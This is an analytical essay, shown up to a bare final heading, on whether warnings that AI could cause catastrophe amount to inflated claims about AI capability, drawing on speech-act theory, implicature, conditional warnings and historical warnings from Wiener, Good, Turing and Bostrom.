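# Does warning of AI danger commit the warner to inflated claims about AI capability?

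## The argument that a warning is also a boast

When people warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could do terrible harm, critics often accuse them of advertising it. The critics reason that only an enormously capable technology could be so dangerous, so calling AI dangerous also means calling it powerful. The argument was in the newspapers by 2023. It came back in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, supported Coxon and put the chance of human extinction from AI in the next ten years above 10 percent.

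Michael Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, makes the argument in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, an October commentary for Fortune: "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails." He reasons that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technologies in history, and that nothing could be more powerful than a technology that can cause extinction. In his account, the investment pays off only if people use AI at work and in their private lives, which they will do only if they think it is good enough, and a machine that could kill us all sounds as if it is.

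Richard Seymour had made much the same case a few weeks earlier, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Seymour argues that insiders who say their product could end humanity are claiming that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Seymour calls this criti-hype, a term that Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined in 2021 and defined as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". A critic guilty of it accepts exaggerated claims about a technology and turns them into fears.

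The meaning of criti-hype has shifted a little since then. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, cites Vinsel for the point that critics of technology, as well as its developers, describe AI in magical or superhuman language. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, uses the term more narrowly, for exaggerated self-criticism by which technology firms promote their own power. This definition includes a motive, whereas Vinsel's requires only that the criticism feed on some hype. Under either definition, a critic who calls a warning criti-hype assumes that somebody exaggerated and still has to show it.

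### The argument step by step

Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. The warner says that AI could cause great harm.
2. Only a very capable system could cause it.
3. So the warner says that AI is, or soon will be, very capable.
4. The evidence does not support that.
5. So the warner has inflated AI's capability.

If a warning inflates AI's capability, the argument goes, it also advertises AI, because people buy, fund and adopt what they believe to be powerful. Marx (2026) makes this argument in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, saying that predictions of civilizational disaster impress potential investors.

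Critics rarely state premise 2, but their argument depends on it. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a 22-word statement from the Center for AI Safety, which called for the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Griffin (2023), in *The real reason companies are warning*, called this a kind of reverse marketing campaign and glossed its message as "our products are so powerful and so new" that they could wipe out the world. But the statement mentions no product and doesn't describe what any system can do. Griffin relied on premise 2 to move from a claim about risk to a claim about products. Most readers probably do the same without noticing, because something that could kill everybody sounds like it must be very good at something.

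Supporters of the industry also make this argument. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a paper that breaks down published opinions on AI risk into numbered premises, attributes to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen the complaint that warners contradict themselves by imagining systems able to destroy the world yet so limited that a bug in the code could derail them. So an investor who is optimistic about AI and a writer in a socialist magazine both find a claim of great capability in the same warnings. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* states the conclusion most plainly, that boosters and doomers "both ultimately proclaim the technology’s awesome power".

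Line 3 requires more than the truth of premise 2, however. The warner must also accept premise 2, or be someone whom others may fairly hold to it, because people do not say everything that follows from what they say. For example, a child who says there is water in the glass has not said there is hydrogen in it.

The word "AI" is also ambiguous here. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, argue that AI is not one thing, and that talking as if it were leads to confused criticism and policy that fails. They regard extinction warnings as inflated, but their point also counts against Serazio's line about the emails. The AI that wipes out civilization in Coxon's warning is a superintelligence that nobody had built when Coxon wrote, while the AI that handles work emails is a product on sale. Because one word covers both, the inference from the first to the second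 sounds safer than it is.

The critics also make different accusations, and only those who rely on premise 4 accuse warners of inflated claims. Serazio never asserts premise 4, and writes that the risks can be real and so can the rewards of a trillion-dollar share offering. Griffin goes further and calls the danger "very real indeed". Their charge goes from line 1 to line 3 and then directly to the sale, and a warner could be guilty of it without saying anything false or unsupported. Jones does assert premise 4, without qualification, saying there is no evidence that AI will wipe out humanity or that it can improve itself in the way the warners fear. Seymour also relies on it, mainly on the ground that language models have no goals of their own.

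### Five terms and a guard dog

Much of the dispute comes from running together things that an ordinary example keeps apart. Take a guard dog.

*Capability* is what a system can do when someone sets it a task, and how reliably. A guard dog, for example, might bark at strangers nine nights out of ten and be able to bite through a coat sleeve. *Delegated power* is the access and authority that people give a system, however able it is. The dog's owner can keep it on a chain or let it run loose with the gate open. *Danger* is how likely a system is to cause harm in a given setting, and how much. The dog is far more dangerous to the postman off the chain, though its teeth and training are the same. *Usefulness* is what a system is worth to someone who pays for it. A scrapyard might pay well for a dog that a family in a third-floor flat wouldn't want. An *inflated claim* is a claim that a system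 can do more than the evidence available at the time supports. A breeder makes an inflated claim by promising that the dog can tell a burglar from a postman without having tested it on either.

Premise 2 connects danger to capability but leaves out the power people delegate to AI. The omission matters because some people who warn about AI think very little of its abilities. Random Lengths News' *The Danger Isn’t That AI Is Too Smart—It’s That It’s Stupid* (2026) dismisses the fear of superintelligence as "far too friendly to AI". It warns instead that people have put unintelligent systems in charge of consequential decisions, and that catastrophe may follow. It therefore makes the warning in line 1 and denies the capability claim in line 3 without contradiction. Branko Marcetic's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (Jacobin, 2026) argues that overstatement of AI's abilities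 has encouraged its use in war and health care, for which it is not ready. In this case, inflated claims lead people to delegate more power to AI, which increases the danger even though its capability has not changed.

### When a capability claim is inflated

Suppose a dog's owner hangs a sign on the gate that reads "Beware of the dog". The owner is warning burglars and also making a claim about what the dog can do. That same claim is exaggerated if the dog is an elderly spaniel, but not if it is a mastiff that has already bitten two people.

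The same goes for AI. A critic who has established lines 1 to 3 has shown only that the warner makes a capability claim. To show that the claim is hype, the critic must also establish premise 4.

Thais defines AI hype as any claim about performance or capability that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. Empirical support means reproducible research whose results hold outside the original experiment, and which the researchers describe precisely. (Reporting a high score on a multiple-choice test as "language understanding" is not precise enough.) Theoretical support means a derivation from statistical or mathematical theory. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) quotes a different definition, from the philosopher Adriana Placani, on which hype is the misrepresentation and overinflation of what AI can do. The two definitions differ over systems that do not exist yet. Nobody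 can run a reproducible experiment on a future machine, so by Thais's standard nearly any claim about its abilities is hype, including the claim that future machines will never be able to do what the warner fears. A critic who uses this standard against the warner must therefore apply it equally to anyone who makes the opposite forecast.

The evidence also varies between capability claims, as a case from December 2026 shows. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that AI companies had privately told the US government about previously unknown weaknesses in present-day encryption. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, then urged the operators of sensitive networks to upgrade at once. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA called the discoveries, together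 with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". In a joint statement with two other government bodies, however, the NSA said that recent AI achievements posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the encryption now in use.

That warning includes a claim about capability, since part of the threat comes from what AI can now do. A newspaper reader could not tell whether the claim was inflated, because an official would not name the companies and the nature of the discovery was unclear. The government had the companies' disclosures and the public did not, so "the evidence available at the time" was different for the NSA than for everyone else. An outsider could fairly have called premise 4 unsettled, but not true.

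In TechCentral.ie's *Time to take the emotion out of the great AI debate*, a columnist who is generally scornful of AI talk took the encryption warning seriously but reported seeing no convincing evidence that superintelligent AI will wipe out life on Earth. These positions are consistent because they concern two different capability claims, which the columnist judged on separate evidence.

Some warnings state the capability claim outright. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote "Superintelligence is arriving" in a post that also warned of humanity losing control of it. Premise 2 hardly matters for a warning like Wang's, because the speaker has asserted line 3 directly. The charge of inflation then depends on premise 4.

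Jones offers two weak reasons for premise 4. The first is that Coxon gave little detail about how extinction would happen. But premise 4 concerns the evidence that exists, and a resignation post may cite very little of it. The second is that technology executives have a poor record as forecasters. Bill Gates, for example, said in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years. A poor record is a good reason to check the next forecast, but it is no substitute for checking it. Gates was also promising a benefit, so his mistake is weak evidence against people who warn of danger.

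### Motive is a separate question

None of the five lines mentions what the warner believes or wants. Coxon seems to have expected an attack on motives, and wrote that the post was "not a marketing stunt". The more careful critics don't make that attack. Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith, and Serazio counts such warnings as part of the sales pitch "intentional or not".

Critics who make this argument are right to set aside the warner's sincerity, because it doesn't show whether the warning is inflated. A dog owner may be honestly terrified of his spaniel, but his "Beware of the dog" sign is still an exaggeration. Another owner may care only about putting off burglars and never have looked closely at his dog, but if it is a mastiff, his sign is accurate. Similarly, a sincere warner may have to answer for a false claim about AI, and what a cynical warner says may be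 true.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, separate the motive for a warning from its truth on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the question *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*. They write that questions about whether executives are drumming up hype or posing as the good guys "don’t bear on the facts about how smart machines would behave". Whether talk of danger is profitable does not affect whether the danger is real. The same holds for capability. A company may profit from announcing that its model can find flaws in encryption, but that does not affect whether the model can find them.

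This is a good answer to anyone who concludes from the greed of executives that AI must be harmless. It doesn't answer Serazio, who doesn't conclude that and whose complaint would hold even if every warning were true. Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that considering profit can help a little in judging how far to trust the executives, and this matters most when outsiders cannot inspect the evidence. Someone who has only a company's word for a discovery has reason to trust the claim less if the company gains from being believed. That leaves the listener unsure what the system can do, but it doesn't show that the company has exaggerated.

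## What a warning commits its speaker to

Critics argue that someone who warns of harm from AI is also committed to a claim about its capability. Whether that is fair depends on how the capability claim relates to the warning, and philosophers of language have tests for this.

The strongest relation is *entailment*. One statement entails another if the first cannot be true while the second is false, so asserting the first and denying the second is a contradiction. For example, "The dog bit the postman" entails that the dog bit somebody, so an owner contradicts himself if he says that his dog bit the postman but that it has never bitten anyone.

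A *presupposition* is something that people take for granted both when they make a statement and when they deny it. Someone who says "The dog has stopped biting people" and someone who says "The dog hasn't stopped biting people" disagree, but both take for granted that the dog used to bite. *Presupposing* (Simons 2010) starts from the looser, everyday sense of the word, in which to presuppose something is simply to assume it.

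An *implicature* is something a speaker suggests without saying. The philosopher Paul Grice introduced the idea in *Logic and Conversation*. His test for one is cancellation, which means the speaker can add "but I don't mean that" without contradiction. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she replies that she has to work. Alan will gather that she isn't going, but Barb could cancel that suggestion by adding "so I'll be late".

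### Two warnings put to the tests

Someone who says "This model is too dangerous to release" and someone who denies it both presuppose that the model exists and that somebody could release it. Neither presupposition is about how capable the model is.

"This model is too dangerous to release, but releasing it couldn't hurt anyone" is a contradiction, so calling a model too dangerous to release entails that releasing it could do harm, and enough harm to outweigh the reasons for releasing it. That danger depends on the setting as well as on the model. A speaker can say without contradiction, "This model is too dangerous to release, because it gets drug doses wrong and patients will believe it", even though this calls the model bad at its job. The warning therefore entails only the modest capability to do something that leads to harm once people use the model, such as give a wrong dose.

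Most people will still take the warning to mean that the model is powerful, because companies seldom announce that a product is too bad to sell. When a company calls its new model too dangerous to release, listeners assume that the danger comes from something it does well. This is an implicature, and the company can cancel it by mentioning the drug doses. The company can also assert an ability outright. "Too dangerous to release because it finds flaws in encryption that experts have missed" entails a substantial ability, and a critic can hold the company to that claim without relying on premise 2 (that only a very capable system could cause great harm).

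"AI could one day kill us all" implies even less about the present. Somebody might say "AI could never kill us all" because they think AI will never be very capable, so neither the warning nor its denial presupposes great capability. The warning contradicts "no AI will ever be in a position to", but a speaker can consistently add "but no system that exists today could do it" or "but not for two hundred years". The warning entails that some AI, with whatever access people have given it by then, might cause everyone's death.

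Suppose the warner adds instead that no AI will ever be better than people at anything. Many readers will find this combination of claims implausible, but it isn't contradictory. Inferring great ability from the warning requires premise 2, which is a claim about the world, not about what the words mean. A warner can also make great ability part of the warning by specifying a very capable system. Coxon's warning was about superintelligence, so it does entail that such a system is possible.

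Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024), in *Talking existential risk into being*, attribute more to the warners. They criticize the argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they describe as surpassing human intelligence, is possible if not inevitable and could lead to extinction if nobody controls it. They write that this argument presupposes that AGI is possible, "even likely in the near future". Neither claim is a presupposition by the denial test, since a person can deny that AGI will kill us because they think nobody can build it. But Westerstrand and colleagues use the word in a looser sense, taken from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, for whatever must be correct if a claim is to be true. In that sense, warnings about AGI do presuppose that it is possible. Westerstrand and colleagues argue that the case for this possibility depends on a confusion about whether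 intelligence reduces to the physics of the brain, and if AGI is impossible, the warnings are false. Even in the looser sense, though, the warnings don't presuppose that AGI is near, because someone can consistently say "AGI could kill us all, but it is a century off".

Small changes of wording can add a commitment. "When superintelligence arrives, it could kill us all" takes for granted that superintelligence will arrive, and so does the reply "When superintelligence arrives, it won't be able to kill us". Replacing "when" with "if" removes the presupposition. A critic who finds "when" in a warning has found a real claim about future capability.

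### Warning as something a speaker does

Warning someone might commit the speaker to more than the sentence itself states. The philosopher John Searle set out conditions for acts such as promising and warning in *Speech Acts* (1969). Ayodele (2017), in *The Felicity and Discursive Structure of Warnings on Tobacco Advertisement in Nigeria*, restates the conditions for warning and applies them to the notices that the Nigerian government attaches to tobacco advertisements. Under these conditions, a warning concerns a future event that the speaker thinks will occur, is against the hearer's interest, and may catch the hearer unawares. By issuing the warning, the speaker commits to the claim that the event is bad for the hearer.

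Ayodele also reports Searle's view that most warnings are hypothetical, of the form "if you do not do this, that will happen". Although "will occur" sounds stronger than "could", someone who warns in this way usually hopes the hearer will act, and so treats the harm as possible, not settled. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka's definition of "warn", which Carstens quotes in *Speech act theory in support of idealized warning models*, also requires only that the speaker think the hearer *might* do something that would bring harm.

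None of these conditions refers to what anything can do at present or requires the dangerous thing to be good at something. One of the Nigerian notices warns that smokers are liable to die young, which may be decades away for the reader. Carstens collected safety instructions for ten brands of hair-dryer, and some warn against using the dryer near water, a warning that is as justified for a weak dryer as for a powerful one.

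People don't always follow rules of this kind when they speak. Teaching notes from Hong Kong Polytechnic University point out that people apologise for what their children did and for things they are about to do. Searle's rules would exclude both if they required apologies to concern the speaker's own past acts. So the conditions for warning describe ordinary cases and may not cover every one. Warnings in general don't require a present ability, though some involve one. In "Look out, that dog bites", the speaker asserts it with the words "that dog bites".

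A speaker who warns insincerely is still committed to the truth of the warning. Ayodele observes that the Nigerian government earns revenue from the tobacco companies and argues that this conflict of interest may undermine the sincerity of its notices. But even a government that secretly hoped people would go on smoking would have told them that smoking is dangerous, and would have to answer for that claim if it were false. The same goes for an AI company that warns about what it is building. In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, Searle distinguishes the point of a speech act from its effect on hearers, and holds that many such acts are not defined by any particular effect.

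### Why people hear more than the warner said

Grice thought that conversation works because people expect one another to follow certain maxims: be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Hearers use these expectations to fill in what a speaker leaves out. When the head of an AI company says in an interview that AI could one day kill us all, a listener may suspect that the danger is near, because otherwise the speaker would not mention it now or would have said it was centuries away. The listener may also suppose that the speaker has seen evidence. Sperber and Wilson (1996) argue more generally in *Relevance* that to communicate is to claim somebody's attention, and so to imply that the information is worth having.

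But people can have other good reasons to warn about a danger now. Doctors warn teenagers about smoking because it is easier not to start than to stop, and a person might warn about AI early because laws and treaties take years to make. A listener can infer from the warning that the danger is near only by assuming that distant dangers aren't worth mentioning, which the speaker hasn't said.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes implicating, which speakers do, from inferring, which hearers do. Serazio's step from wiping out civilization to handling work emails is an inference. To count it as part of the warner's message, a critic would have to show that the warner meant to convey it.

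Hearers may also take "if" in a warning to mean "only if". The linguists Michael Geis and Arnold Zwicky described this inference in 1971 and called it conditional perfection. Their example was "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars". Hearers often take this to mean that you will get the money *only* if you mow the lawn, though strictly speaking you might also get five dollars for washing the car. *Conditional Strengthening* (von Fintel 2001) studies the inference. *Towards an explanatory account of conditional perfection* (Nadathur 2015) notes that people make it with promises and threats, and relates it to the fallacy of affirming the consequent, which here would mean concluding from your getting five dollars that you must have mown the lawn. Linguists disagree about how regularly hearers make the inference.

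A hearer who perfects the conditional "If anyone builds a superintelligence, it could kill everyone" concludes that *only* a superintelligence could kill everyone, which is a version of premise 2. The critic needs to infer great capability from great harm, which is the converse of the warner's inference. Critics rarely state premise 2, perhaps because they think the warner has already said it. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional of this kind, and it leaves open that something much less intelligent might kill everyone.

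### An experiment with a missing projector

Morency, Oswald and de Saussure, in *Explicitness, implicitness and commitment attribution*, distinguish a speaker's actual commitment from the commitment hearers attribute to the speaker. Experiments can measure only the attributed commitment, but it matters to a warner's reputation.

Mazzarella, Reinecke and colleagues (2018), in *Saying, presupposing and implicating*, recruited 291 people online and gave each of them one of four stories set at work. In one, the participant is a supervisor who finds the projector missing just before giving a presentation. Adam says that Louis removed it. Peter presupposes that somebody did, by saying "It was Louis who removed the projector". Joe only suggests it, by saying that Louis gave a presentation at the central office yesterday. Each participant heard from two colleagues and then learned that both were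 wrong, because somebody had merely misplaced the projector. The participant then chose which of the two to give a demeaning project, as a measure of punishment, and which to ask for advice about kindergartens, as a measure of trust.

Asked to choose between a colleague who had stated the falsehood and one who had implicated it, 73 percent of participants (30 of 41) trusted the one who had implicated it, as did 70 percent (35 of 50) in a repeat of the experiment. When the choice was between colleagues who had implicated and presupposed it, 77 percent (30 of 39) trusted the one who had implicated it. Participants were about equally likely to trust a colleague who had presupposed it as one who had stated it, and a follow-up with 151 people found an almost exactly even split. Punishment did not differ significantly in any of these comparisons.

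The result about presupposition may matter most for warnings. The follow-up included a clause beginning with "after", which presupposes an event much as "when" does. A warner who says "when superintelligence arrives" should expect listeners to treat the arrival as a claim the warner has made.

The experiment doesn't show that people let speakers off for what they merely suggest. Participants had to pick one colleague, so somebody who blamed both heavily, and one of them slightly more, gave the same answer as somebody who excused Joe altogether. There is also a detail in the method that bears on what audiences predictably infer. Mazzarella and colleagues left out 130 people who, when asked at the end, would not agree that the implicating speaker had meant the false claim. That is about six in ten of the people who heard from such a speaker, in stories written to produce the inference. (They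 answered after learning that the claim was false, which may have put some of them off, and including them did not weaken the result on trust.)

Other evidence favours the critic. *Commitment and communication* reports three studies of promises in which people held speakers to what they meant, not just what they said. How strongly they did so depended on how much the hearer was relying on the promise. This is compatible with the earlier findings, since a speaker who hints can lose less trust and still be bound by the hint. Neither set of experiments used warnings. But the public has to rely on AI companies for claims it mostly cannot check, so people may well hold those companies to their hints.

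### Answering for what an audience will infer

A critic can therefore make a better argument that doesn't rely on entailment. People who speak in public know roughly how their audience will take a remark, and they should answer for that as well as for the literal words. Mazzarella and colleagues adapt an example from Grice. Mary fears that her husband is having an affair and asks her friend Susy what she thinks. Susy says that she saw him at the cinema with a woman, knowing that the woman was his sister. Susy can deny that she meant to suggest an affair without contradicting herself, but Mary is unlikely to believe her, so the implicature is cancellable but not plausibly deniable. An executive who calls a model too dangerous to release, and is happy for everyone to conclude that it is brilliant, is in the same position as Susy.

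Philosophers disagree about how much such a speaker is responsible for. According to Mazzarella and colleagues, Elizabeth Fricker holds that speakers take full and undeniable responsibility only for what they explicitly state, while Jörg Meibauer holds that they are just as committed to what they implicate, since a deliberately false implicature is a lie. Hall and Mazzarella (2023) describe an intermediate view, on which the hearer shares responsibility for what is implicated because the hearer infers it. Susy did something wrong, and that is enough for the critic's argument even if Meibauer is mistaken.

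But this kind of responsibility differs from logical commitment in what happens when the inferred claim turns out to be false. If a warning entails a capability claim and that claim is false, the warning is false too, and the speaker has to withdraw it. Susy did see Mary's husband with a woman, so when Mary learns that there was no affair, Susy owes her an apology and a correction but has no false statement to retract. Likewise, a warner who let people believe that today's chatbots are better than they are owes them a correction about chatbots, but the warning about a future system may still be true. Von Fintel draws a similar distinction when he remarks that it is often easier to decide whether a speaker bears some responsibility for an inference than whether the inference is part of what the utterance means.

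A speaker's responsibility for what listeners infer also depends on the audience, while what a statement entails does not. "This model is too dangerous to release" will suggest at a product launch that the model is highly capable, but at a meeting about hospital safety it may suggest that the model is defective. So the critic has to show, case by case, that the audience would predictably infer high capability and that the speaker did nothing to prevent it.

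The standard applies to critics as well. Anyone who writes that extinction warnings are a sales pitch can predict that some readers will conclude AI is harmless. Serazio helped prevent this by writing that the risks can be real, and warners can protect themselves in the same way.

### What a disclaimer cancels

Suppose the warner says "AI could one day kill us all, but present systems cannot do this". The disclaimer cancels the suggestion that today's products have the dangerous ability. The warner is still committed to what the warning entails, that some future AI might kill everyone, and to any great capability included in their description of that AI. The disclaimer also does little to cancel the suggestion that such an AI might exist as soon as next year, so a warner who doesn't want to suggest this must say so separately.

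The same disclaimer, that no present system can do the harm in question, fails when it is attached to "This model is too dangerous to release". The model is itself a present system, so if the disclaimer is true, that harm is no reason to withhold it. A disclaimer can cancel a statement's implicatures, which it only suggests, but not its entailments, which must be true if the statement is. A company that wants to avoid boasting about its model needs a different disclaimer, such as "it is no more capable than its rivals, but we haven't fixed its mistakes".

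"Present systems cannot do this" is also a capability claim. It needs as much evidence as the opposite claim, and a warner who gets it wrong has led people to underestimate present systems. "I know of no evidence that present systems can do this" is safer, but it does less to cancel the suggestion that they can, because it leaves that possibility open.

The timing of a disclaimer also matters. Susy's explanation sounded like an excuse partly because it came after Mary had drawn her conclusion. Mazzarella and colleagues also compared a coworker who was sure that Louis had taken the projector with one who said "I think" and "I'm not sure". After both proved wrong, 84 percent of participants (31 of 37) preferred to trust the one who had hedged. This is only indirect evidence about disclaimers, because the hedge expressed doubt about the claim itself, whereas a disclaimer blocks a further claim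 that hearers might add. But it suggests that listeners give speakers credit for caution they show at the time. If a speaker includes a disclaimer and a newspaper prints the warning without it, the newspaper is responsible for much of what its readers infer.

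## Whether warnings about future AI say anything about present AI

A *conditional warning* has the form "If anyone builds a system of this kind, this harm may follow". For example, an engineer might say, "If lorries heavier than forty tonnes use this bridge, it may collapse". That can be true even if no lorry in the country weighs more than thirty tonnes, and even if nobody ever builds one heavier than forty, perhaps because the warning deterred manufacturers. Likewise, "If anyone builds a superintelligence, it could kill everyone" doesn't entail that a superintelligence exists, that one is near or that anyone will ever build one.

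Probability makes this more exact. Let S stand for "somebody builds a superintelligence" and C for "it causes a catastrophe". The probability that both happen is

P(S and C) = P(S) × P(C given S)

where P(C given S) is the probability of the catastrophe supposing that somebody has built the system. A conditional warning claims that P(C given S) is high enough to worry about. It puts no figure on P(S), which could be 90 percent or one in a million. (The warner does have to think S possible, since there is little point in warning people about something that cannot happen.)

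People often quote conditional and unconditional estimates of AI risk side by side. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) lists several people who left AI companies and now warn about AI. One of them, Paul Christiano, put the chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level at 50 percent. Another, Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 percent. Christiano's estimate is conditional on AI reaching human level, so someone who expects that to happen in 2500 could agree with it. Kokotajlo's estimate is unconditional. AI can't kill everyone unless somebody builds AI capable of it, so he must think it at least that likely that somebody will.

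### Early warners and the machines they had

Some of the best-known early warnings came from people who thought the machines of their day were weak. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) reported that learning machines played "a fair amateur game at chess" and that the human brain was far better at the higher areas of logic. He warned that if machines became more efficient and worked at a higher psychological level, they would come closer to ruling over people, as the novelist Samuel Butler had foreseen. He gave no date for this, and he declined to commit himself even to the prediction by some of his friends that a machine would play master chess within 10 to 25 years. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he said that computers might get the upper hand if people were unrealistic about them, and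 blamed "intellectual laziness" about what machines can and cannot do.

Wiener did make some claims about the machines of his time. He wrote that after 10 to 20 hours of play, a checkers program could beat the person who had programmed it, and that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". A critic could have checked these capability claims in 1960. But they are separate from his conditional warning about much better machines. If the checkers program had turned out to be a fraud, Wiener would have had to withdraw that claim, but his warning could still have been true.

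In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". This argument doesn't depend on what computers could do in the 1960s. But Good also wrote that it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build the machine within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). Nobody did, which counts against the forecast but doesn't affect the argument about what would follow if one were built.

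Good was also not simply predicting doom, since he opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He wrote in his most famous sentence that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the sentence usually leave out the proviso. This turns Good's claim into an unconditional promise, although he knew the condition might fail.

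Alan Turing, Good's wartime colleague, had chosen his words less cautiously. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes a 1951 passage in which Turing wrote that "once the machine thinking method has started" it would probably soon outstrip us. "Once", like "when", implies that machine thinking will start.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if we some day build machines that surpass us in general intelligence, our fate will depend on them as the fate of gorillas now depends on us. He wrote in the preface that his argument did not require a breakthrough to be close. He also gave a very broad forecast, in which human-level machine intelligence had a sizeable chance of arriving by the middle of the century and some chance of arriving much sooner or much later. A reader could reject that forecast and still accept the comparison with gorillas.

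The computer scientist Andrew Ng made the best-known complaint about such warnings in 2015, when he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He meant that nobody needs to work on the problem now. That is compatible with thinking that more advanced AI might be dangerous, just as Mars might run short of room if billions of people lived there.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in *Human Compatible* (2019) that nobody is seriously trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas many people are spending a great deal of money to make AI more capable. He thought a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there. Russell was making a claim about what people are now trying to do, not about what their machines can do. Ng could have answered that the effort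 to improve AI would fail for a long time yet, as the alchemists' efforts did. The two would then disagree about P(S) and about dates.

### How "if" turns into "now"

The best objection to conditional warnings accepts their logic but criticises how people use them. Writing about nanotechnology and human enhancement in *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) complained of a "radical foreshortening of the conditional", in which a speaker begins with a technology that is merely possible, then treats it as a fact whose consequences demand immediate attention.

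One of his examples concerns ageing. He thinks it legitimate to say that if we could ever conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. The foreshortened version is that anyone who doubts today that research will bring immortality is complicit in murder. Someone warning about AI does the same if they go from "If anyone builds a superintelligence, it could kill everyone" to "Superintelligence will kill everyone unless we act this year" without further argument.

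Nordmann criticised a forecast about brain implants. In 2002, paralysed patients with implants could send 2 bits of information a minute to a computer, and four years later they could send 40, or about five letters. The draft minutes of a workshop suggested that, at "a similar rate of progress", patients might communicate at the speed of speech by 2020. But "a similar rate" could mean adding the same number of bits each year, which gives about 173 bits a minute by 2020, or some 22 letters, or it could mean a twentyfold increase every four years, which gives about 1.4 million bits a minute. The two measurements fit both curves, so anyone who picks one needs a further reason. Nordmann argued that people had stopped asking for one because of the popularity of Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip.

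Nordmann contrasted this with global warming. When people heard that the Netherlands would be under water if current trends continued, they asked whether the trends would continue and whether anyone could stop them, rather than debating the ethics of underwater life. Those questions are about the past and the present, and he argues that present conditions alone decide whether the "if" clause can come true.

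This is a fair demand to make of anyone who wants action and not just agreement. But it doesn't require the warner to claim that present AI systems can do much, because present conditions also include money, computer chips and the number of people doing research.

Nordmann also accused Bostrom of treating uncertainty as evidence. Bostrom had written in 2006 that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI depends on a big assumption that could be false, so it is important to consider that somebody might build it. Nordmann is right that failing to rule something out doesn't make it likely. But Bostrom asked readers only to consider the possibility, which requires less evidence than asking them to expect it.

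In "Ethics, Speculation, and Values" (2008), the philosopher Rebecca Roache answered Nordmann's claim that ethical concern is a scarce resource which people squander on incredible futures. She argued that a rule against speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and exclude some of our most important ethical projects. She called speculation a red herring, and held that people should attend to what is most valuable, which need not be what is most current or most likely. By ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, an outcome that is bad enough is worth preparing for even when it is very unlikely. On this reasoning, a 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people is as bad as the certain death of 80 million.

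Roache's argument is a good defence of thinking about remote dangers, but it doesn't justify dropping the "if", because a cost-benefit calculation goes wrong when it treats a 1 percent chance as a certainty. The calculation also needs a probability with some support, or any story with enough victims would justify any expense. An opinion piece for the Oxford Martin School takes a middle position, arguing that the more we have to guess about a technology's features, the more we should confine ourselves to theory and avoid practical recommendations. Urueña (2022) argues that Nordmann overlooked the many different ways people anticipate the future. For instance, someone can explore a scenario without predicting it.

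Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) applied Nordmann's criticism to AI by reviewing 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk. They found that calculations of probabilities, thresholds and dates were "very widespread". Several papers cited a survey in which experts, on average, gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2061. One paper argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, and another gave a 5 percent chance of artificial general intelligence within a few years. Some writers thought such AI might emerge with hardly any notice. Bareis and colleagues argue that these numbers look objective and precise, and imply that action is needed. They also found that almost none of the papers discussed the chips, investment, data and politics on which AI development depends. One exception was David Thorstad's paper, which argued that physical limits and scarce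 resources would slow that development.

A date given without any discussion of chips or money has little support, so this finding is a serious criticism of much of the academic literature up to September 2024, when Bareis and colleagues ran their search. They don't report how many of the 81 papers made such calculations, so "very widespread" is their own judgment. They also conclude that these futures are "wishful worries" rather than plausible trajectories, which is more than they have shown, because a forecast can be plausible even if the people who made it argued for it badly. They also object to the alarmist framing of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, and quote a passage about harms from AI models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". That phrase may have other faults, but it makes no claim about present models.

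### What urgency adds

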